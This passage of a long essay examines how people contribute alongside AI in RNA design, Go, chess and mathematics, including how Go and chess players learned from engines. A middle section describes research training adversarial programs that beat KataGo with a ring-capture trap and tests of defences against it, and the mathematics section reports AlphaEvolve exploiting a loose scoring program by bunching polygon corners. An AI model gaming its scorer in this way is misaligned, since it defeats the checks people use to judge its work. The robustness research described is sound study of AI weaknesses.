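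RNA's three-dimensional structure is such a case, because predictions of it are still poor. Some of the new data will come from laboratories. Michelle Franklin (2026), in *New $15M Department of Energy Genesis Award*, reports that Navtej Toor, who co-wrote the contest paper, will expand the library of known RNA structures to train AI models. Das Lab still sees a use for the public, and in February 2026 it announced a project that combines AI, very large data sets and crowdsourcing.

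Players proposed half of the targets in Round 3, including Kissing Multiloops. Each new contest needs someone to choose its problems, so this role looks more likely to last than supplying rules or data. The evidence is weak, though, because nobody has asked an AI system to propose targets. A program could easily generate thousands of pseudoknots, but it is less clear whether it would pick shapes that are interesting, possible to build and hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones. A future round could test this by mixing unlabeled targets from players and programs.

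Some players also moved from designing molecules to studying them. In 2020 a group of them noticed an unusual pattern in the SHAPE data for long runs of A. They published it in what Das Lab calls the first peer-reviewed scientific paper written entirely by videogame players, and the laboratory confirmed the finding in a companion paper. One of the named players, Jill Townley, was later the first author of the paper on the contest. Noticing an unexpected result is a different skill from solving a puzzle, and the contest didn't measure it. But a single case from before RNet can't show that people are still better at it than current AI systems.

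Players might also remain useful by finding different answers from the AI methods. In Round 4, each side missed one target, apparently not the same one, since the Round 3 shape was the only one that neither side solved. A laboratory can test both sides' designs, so it doesn't have to guess which side to trust, the problem that defeated most of the human-AI teams in earlier experiments. But the AI methods also differ from one another. Townley and colleagues found that each explores its own narrow region of possible sequences, and recommend using several together. A player's design is therefore now worth testing only if it adds more than a design from another AI method would.

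Players keep receiving new kinds of task. Santa Cruz Works' *RNA Rescue challenge invites players to solve puzzles and advance RNA therapeutics* describes one in which they help design an RNA drug for haemophilia A, an inherited bleeding disorder. Michael Stone, one of the scientists involved, hopes they will find designs that standard screening would miss. If earlier tasks are a guide, players will have their best chance before there is enough data to train a model. For pseudoknots, there was enough data within a year of the first direct contest.

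## Did Go and chess players learn from machines that outplay them?

Eterna players' rules and data ended up in software, but in Go and chess, knowledge has also passed from machines to people. Professional Go players began to choose better moves after studying programs that had beaten them, and memorised openings probably explain only part of the improvement. A small experiment suggests that chess grandmasters can learn ideas extracted from a program's internal workings. In both games, the machines are still far stronger than the players.

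### AlphaGo's matches

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in a private match. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, one to select moves and one to predict the winner. It learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee had expected to win every game. Fortune (2017) reported in January that an updated version had won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading players. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the reigning world champion.

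### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, a free Go program that is much stronger than any person. KataGo picked its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, using about 10,000 simulated continuations per decision. The quality of the human move is

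Q = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

where W_AI and W_human are the two estimated chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97.

The average quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began departing from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records, and subtracted its number from 60 to get a novelty score. A game whose first new sequence appears at move 10 scores 50. These scores tend to fall over time because a growing record contains more sequences, but they jumped after AlphaGo.

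The new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, a game's first new move scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the new ones by 1.11, which left the new ones only 0.09 points behind. In these estimates new moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, although Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* gives the impression that they had become better.

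### Memory or understanding?

Players could have produced both changes by memorising and repeating the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways. First they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest still improved after 2016. This is only limited evidence against memorisation, because a player might have memorised a good move from another program, or KataGo's second choice, and that move would have remained in the sample.

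The second test covered moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a player can't have memorised the whole position. Move quality still rose. In the third test, players replied better after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. But some memorised knowledge could still have helped in both tests, because a corner can look familiar when the whole position is new, and players can study replies to common mistakes in advance.

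The last two tests dealt with novelty. The rise remained when the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record and dated them just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that a human who copied one of those sequences would not be credited with inventing it.

Together, the tests make pure memorisation unlikely, though they can't show how much of the gain came from memory. The rest looks like improved intuition, which is plausible given how professionals now train. They used to learn from books, old games and discussions after a match, none of which could quantify the effect of a move. Programs now estimate that effect for every move, giving players the prompt, clear feedback they need to develop intuition.

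### Who improved, and when in the game

DeepMind published a paper about AlphaGo in 2016 but did not release the program. Professionals could first train with a program stronger than themselves in February 2017, when a major update made the Go program Leela superhuman. (The Leela in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation is a chess program.) *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares games from before and after that update. It uses a later program, Leela Zero, to evaluate 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in 24,973 games between 2015 and 2019.

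Choi and colleagues' main measure covers the first 30 moves of a game, 15 by each player. Before the release, a professional's move reduced the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards this loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. They also analysed later stages and found the largest gains early in the game, when players are least certain which moves are good. Opening positions also recur more often than later ones, so they are easier to study at home.

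Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Professionals at every level improved, but weaker ones improved the most. In an October 2023 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that players in countries with more exposure to AI also improved more.

The players probably learned from AI rather than just continuing an earlier trend. Before the program's release, move quality rose by only 0.007 points per quarter, and afterwards it rose by a further 0.116 points per quarter. Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often. Among younger players, the extra increase was 3.1 percentage points for matches with its first choice, 2.5 for any of its top three and 1.8 for any of its top five. Studying the program's best moves would produce this pattern. Players must have learned the moves beforehand, since professional matches ban the use of programs.

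Much of the improvement came from avoiding bad moves. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft with nearly the same sample, defined an error as a move that cut the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. After the release, players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and the drop in their chance of winning from their worst mistake was four to seven percentage points smaller.

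Nobody recorded which professionals trained with AI or for how long, so the study has no clean control group. Many older players probably used the programs too. If so, the comparison by age understates the effect. Players also learned from Leela Zero, the same program the study used to rate their moves, so copying it guaranteed a good score. This matters less here than it would in most subjects, because the programs outplay everyone.

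### The same openings

Go players have long studied joseki, standard sequences in a corner of the board that give both sides a fair result. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board. For years the four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total, but after 2017 the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most popular pattern of the AI period had almost never appeared before, and it soon made up 18.7% of play.

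The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, the usual measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a fall from 200 equally used patterns to 20. The best players converged most. Between 2003 and 2021, ten patterns grew from 4% to 67% of those started by the top tenth of players. The same ten patterns grew from 2% to 53% of those started by the bottom tenth.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the top players understand the programs' moves better, since the moves come without explanations and players have to work out how to continue. Weaker professionals could still have improved their move quality more because they were making more mistakes to begin with.

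Players could become both more uniform and more original because the two findings concern different parts of play. Shin and colleagues looked for the first new sequence on the whole board, while *The dual edges of AI* counted patterns within one corner. Players can combine the same few patterns in a new order. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse gives a reason they might do so. He says AI taught players that they can break off any pattern partway through and play elsewhere on the board if a move there is more valuable.

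Professionals now spend less time thinking about standard patterns and more about the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare. The programs seem to have shifted human originality to those stages. Whether originality has increased or decreased overall depends on how one measures it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had to guess the ideas behind a program's moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people. They first chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Those positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training.

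The next step was to turn ideas into something measurable. AlphaZero's network converts a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these numbers, so that the product v·z is higher when the concept is more strongly present. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for the simplest v that could account for a preference:

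minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ comes from the continuation AlphaZero selected and z_t⁻ from one it rejected. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero. For a concept that AlphaZero chose moves to avoid, the inequality reverses.

Most of these directions were useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts they report in detail, the student learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

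The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but it can't prove that no grandmaster ever had the idea.

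Four grandmasters then took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

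| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left a weakness near the enemy king that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses, but the grandmaster hadn't seen this use of the technique. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four on new puzzles.

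The result is encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this average and this mix of results imply at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less certain.

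The design also leaves other explanations open. The study included a comparison with random positions for the student program but no comparison for the grandmasters. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they may have learned only to look for less natural moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. A better test would give some grandmasters unrelated AlphaZero puzzles to study and later check whether either group used the ideas in real games.

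### Opponents who make mistakes

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka compared chess players in Western Europe, where the first commercial chess computers went on sale in 1977, with Soviet players, who got access to them only from about 1989. They estimated that access to a computer raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, which lifts the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on the market, and it was larger in countries with few tournaments, where human opponents were harder to find.

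However, an opponent's blunders raised the chance of winning less for players with access than for players without it, though they helped both groups. Gaessler and Piezunka defined a blunder as a move among the worst 10% by the value it lost. They explain the difference by noting that a computer doesn't get tired or distracted, so people who train with one get less practice at punishing careless mistakes.

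The study has data on where people lived but not on who owned a computer, and Soviet and Western players may have differed in other ways. The early machines were also much weaker than today's. But the finding fits a wider difference between playing well and beating people. Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters often complicate a drawn position, hoping a human opponent will make a mistake, whereas AlphaZero chooses moves as though its opponent will reply as well as possible. A player who learns only from such a program doesn't learn to choose moves that are hard for people to answer.

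### Professional Go ten years later

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends most of his waking hours studying with KataGo before a match, according to Fanatical Futurist (2026). "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. He says his game has changed a lot because he has to follow AI's suggestions to some extent.

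Others have found the change less rewarding. Ke Jie has complained that seeing the same openings over and over makes professional Go less enjoyable, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 because he was unable to beat AI players, according to the headline of an interview he gave that year to the South Korean news agency Yonhap, listed in the *'AlphaGo' directory*. His retirement shows that better training can't replace the ambition to be the best at something, though it doesn't show that professionals left in large numbers.

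AI Productivity reports that more women have climbed the rankings and partly credits AI, which gives strong training to people without access to a top coach. It offers no figures that would separate AI's effect from other causes. Fan Hui, AlphaGo's first professional opponent, said that playing it made him see Go completely differently, and his ranking rose afterwards.

Ratings can't show how much professionals as a group have improved, because they compare players only with one another. A match against a machine gives a rough outside measure. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points of territory. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse calls this extraordinary, since professionals usually win only about 10% of casual games against a strong program with the same handicap. But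 the organisers had turned off some features that make KataGo stronger in handicap games.

In the second game, a very complicated sequence filled one corner of the board. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. This helped him because the sequence used up space where the program might otherwise have recovered the points he started with.

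Even so, the best player in the world needed a large head start against the programs. The gain since 2016 is therefore augmentation, and it is unusually durable because players keep it when they compete without the machine. There is no sign of synergy, since the players in these studies learned from the programs' moves but did not improve on them.

Learning from a machine could even make someone less useful when working with it. A player who adopts KataGo's judgement may also adopt its mistakes, and would then be less likely to notice them. Nobody has tested this in Go. A test could compare how often professionals from before and after 2016 found the right move in positions that KataGo is known to misjudge. Enthusiasts already collect such positions, Morse says, and KataGo's developers use them for further training, so these enthusiasts help improve the machine without having to outplay it.

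## Why could an amateur beat a superhuman Go program?

Professionals study with KataGo because it plays far better than they do. Yet in early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public Go server. He led it to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that a beginner might have noticed in time. Another program had found this weakness, and Pelrine had learned to use it. KataGo's developers have since trained it to resist the trick, but in 2024 researchers were still finding new versions that worked.

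### Groups, liberties and capture

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

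A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group without two eyes may still survive by connecting to a safe group or by capturing the stones around it. Strong players therefore judge whether a group will live long before anyone fills its last liberty.

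### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program with superhuman average play also plays well in the worst case. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines neural-network judgement with search. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined, and more visits per move make the program stronger.

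The researchers froze KataGo so it could no longer learn, then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against the frozen copy. The adversary began by playing random moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's internal workings, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. It first faced an early, weak version of KataGo, then stronger versions, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

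The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass while it was behind on points. The researchers added a rule against passing too early, after which this adversary lost every game. They then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different adversary, which aimed for rings. Training it took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It also beat the unpatched version:

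| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is a poor Go player. After more than 2,300 games against the public, a Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a novice on the research team beat it comfortably. Yet under the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's. The formula fails here because it puts all players on a single scale of strength, while KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary.

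### The trap, and Pelrine's games

Pelrine, a member of the research team, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. From move 20, the adversary built a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. At move 74, the adversary began to surround the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with simple moves that Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo didn't play them and lost the ring.

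KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often changes only one move before the capture. In one game, the estimate fell from 91% to below 1% within two moves, rose again to above 99%, and kept swinging until the ring was captured.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games* identifies his opponent in the 15 games as JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the server. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo received two handicap stones in his 2026 match against KataGo, even though he had five hours per game and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according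 to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026).

Pelrine also seems to have used the plan against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Against Leela Zero, the adversary won only eight of 132 games, while Pelrine won six of nine. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero was allowed up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and 4,096 in those nine games, though Pelrine also beat it once at 100,000. The adversary likely did worse because it kept predicting KataGo's replies, whereas Pelrine understood the plan and could adapt it. Other people have since used the plan against several more Go programs.

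### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator David Wu, posting as lightvector, suspects that the network evaluates a group by something like moving along it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as safe. Wu says such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training does little to push the network toward a better one.

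A person can see where a ring closes and count each liberty once. People also learn capture as a rule that applies to groups of any shape, while the network has to learn from examples which groups are safe. Wu calls his account an oversimplification, and the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The network's internal activity was similar in both up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. The network therefore responds to rings in some way, but this doesn't show that it counts liberties twice.

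Search partly makes up for a network's errors by playing the moves out. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search set longer traps, in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

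### Three kinds of defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had begun in December 2022, was to start some of KataGo's training games from ring positions. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new kinds of ring. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

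For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo has a convolutional network, the usual kind in Go programs, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. This might make it bad at judging a ring that covers a large area, so the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Vision transformer* rates the program's play as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

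Each defended program then faced new adversaries. *Beyond the Board* (2024) supplies one of the results, the 27% in the third row.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on further attacks, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
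| Nine rounds of training | Ring, next adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the fall from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can sometimes defeat an attack that took little compute. But no program withstood every new adversary. Most of the attacks used rings of a slightly different size or shape, which a person could handle just as easily. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

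The transformer's defeats rule out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a shared mistake. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) found the weakness in a convolutional network trained on a million human games, so self-play can't be the whole explanation either. Measured on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the adversary's chance of success was 70% against that network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Wu's account fits both the transformer's defeats and the human-trained network's weakness, because large rings are rare in human games too.

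### Who found the weakness?

The amateur's win owes less to human intuition than it appears to, because the adversary found the way to exploit KataGo, and no person is known to have done so before. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it. They could see when a ring was in danger, but that didn't help while rings hardly ever appeared. Similarly, in Foldit, biochemists recognised the absurd proteins only after players had built them.

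People did contribute to the discovery. Wu had noticed a couple of years earlier that several programs misjudged ring-shaped groups, but nobody had built a strategy on this. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed a position that confused KataGo and inspired the project. The team's patch against early passing then forced the second adversary to find a different weakness. Afterwards, people explained that weakness, used it against other programs and collected new examples for training.

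Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, is a better example of a person finding a weakness unaided. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. Lee said afterwards that move 78 was the only move he could see, which sounds like intuition in the sense of recognition.

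Later analysis found that AlphaGo could have refuted Lee's move, and Lee later attributed his win to a bug. Like the ring attack, the move worked because this particular opponent answered it badly. But Lee lost the fifth game, so the match doesn't show whether he had found a blind spot or caused a single lapse. Pelrine's repeated wins show that he had found a blind spot.

### Do better programs repair the flaw?

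AlphaGo's later wins over leading professionals are only weak support for the objection that these are temporary bugs, which will disappear as programs improve. Those professionals were trying to play good Go, and none had trained for thousands of games to exploit that one program. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Timbers and colleagues in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, at 800 visits per move.

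The ring weakness survived years of self-play, even as KataGo improved overall. Training on a known attack does work against that attack, and it takes relatively little computing. In a nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts this hope, that a few bugs can be fixed, with the possibility that there will always be another exploit. The results up to May 2024 favour the second view, but they come from only a few rounds of repair.

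KataGo has since added transformer networks. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, and KataGo released the networks later. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no results for rings. Ju and colleagues' mixed network is a reason to expect some improvement there, though the failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer gives some reason to doubt it. Resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, so testing the new networks properly would require training a new adversary against them, and the same kind of test matters for supervising AI.

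Until someone shows that the flaw is gone, a person might still improve KataGo's results by watching for large rings and overriding it when one is in danger. That person would have a clear sign that the engine is wrong, which people in most of the override experiments lacked. Overriding would hardly change KataGo's average results in ordinary games, where rings are rare, but it could prevent many losses to an opponent who aims for them. Nobody has tested this, and a person who had learned to watch only for rings would have missed the "gift" attack.

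## What do mathematicians contribute when AI finds the proofs?

In 2021 mathematicians could use a neural network to find that two quantities were related, but they had to work out how and prove it themselves. By November 2026 AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and several other famous conjectures. The Riemann proof began with a mathematician's ideas about the approach, while some of the others took little more than a prompt. People still choose most of the problems. Much of their other work now comes after the proof, when they shorten it, explain it and decide where else to use its ideas, though AI has begun to do some of that too.

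### A pattern in knots

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes two collaborations between DeepMind and university mathematicians. One concerned knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume. The mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

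The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance, so the two were related. The researchers then measured each input's saliency, meaning how much the network's error changed when that input changed slightly. Three inputs mattered much more than the rest, and all three described the surface of a thin tube around the knot.

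András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, the knot theorists on the team, combined the three numbers into one, which they named the natural slope. Imagine a loop around the tube, and a straight path that leaves the loop at a right angle and runs along the tube until it meets the loop again. The slope measures how far the path has wound around the tube by then. The mathematicians first conjectured that for every hyperbolic knot K

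|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. The signature should therefore be about half the slope, with a larger error for knots of larger volume. Several large collections of knots fitted this formula, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it. They proved a corrected version:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

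The new quantity, inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. The bound is therefore loose for such knots, which allows the exceptions.

In this project the network narrowed more than a dozen inputs to three. People chose the question and the inputs, interpreted the three numbers, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review of the paper that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for the knot result, without the network.

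### Writing the score for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does more of the searching itself. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a scoring program rates each new version's output, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method suits problems where the goal is to find the best possible construction, such as an arrangement of points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

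People chose the problems for AlphaEvolve, wrote the programs that scored its constructions, and could add advice to the prompt. Good advice from an expert often led to much better constructions. They had to write the scoring programs carefully because AlphaEvolve was very good at finding loopholes. One problem asked for a polygon in which each corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The scoring program accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made them count as equally far from any corner elsewhere.

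Foldit's players had exploited Rosetta's score in a similar way. The mathematicians could see at once that AlphaEvolve's answer was a cheat, and they learned to use exact arithmetic and stricter limits. But people still had to judge whether the score measured the real goal.

A proof checker such as Lean removes much of this work for problems that ask for a proof. If the theorem is stated correctly, an almost correct proof will not pass. In *Math 2.0*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) cites such checking as one of three reasons why AI companies made such fast progress in mathematics. The other two are that proofs need no laboratory or real-world data, and that AI can learn from a huge mathematical literature.

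### The Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, AI systems solved several old math problems with very little human help. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reports that someone told OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to spend at least eight hours on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. It produced a proof in one hour. Later that month Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed. In both cases, humans contributed by posing a problem that was already famous.

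The Riemann hypothesis took more guidance. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 to describe how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says informally that the number of primes up to n never differs from the total this rule predicts by much more than √n, which is about the difference we would expect if each integer were prime by chance. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. That is about 38,000 fewer than predicted, a difference well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

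Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, the critical line. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. By October AI had also proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 away from the line. Aaronson says this result already has most of the consequences that number theorists wanted.

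Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had secretly planned to work on the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help. The decisive work took less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI released a large batch of AI results, to 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

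### What Alpöge guided and where Claude overtook him

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1970 for an easier version of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. He also made it zero with high multiplicity, meaning roughly that its first few derivatives are zero there as well. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each one as often as its multiplicity. If there are N solutions, each with multiplicity m, then

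N · m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have up to 1,000 distinct solutions if each has multiplicity 1, but only 100 if each has multiplicity 10. Riemann's case is difficult because multiplicity depends on derivatives, and nobody knows a natural way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge recognised one of the arguments released by OpenAI as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. This is intuition in de Groot's and Simon's sense, because he knew the old method well and saw it in unfamiliar material. He and Claude had a simplified problem, a "toy setting", that combined two quite different ideas. Alpöge then steered the work to the situation in number theory that he thought was analogous.

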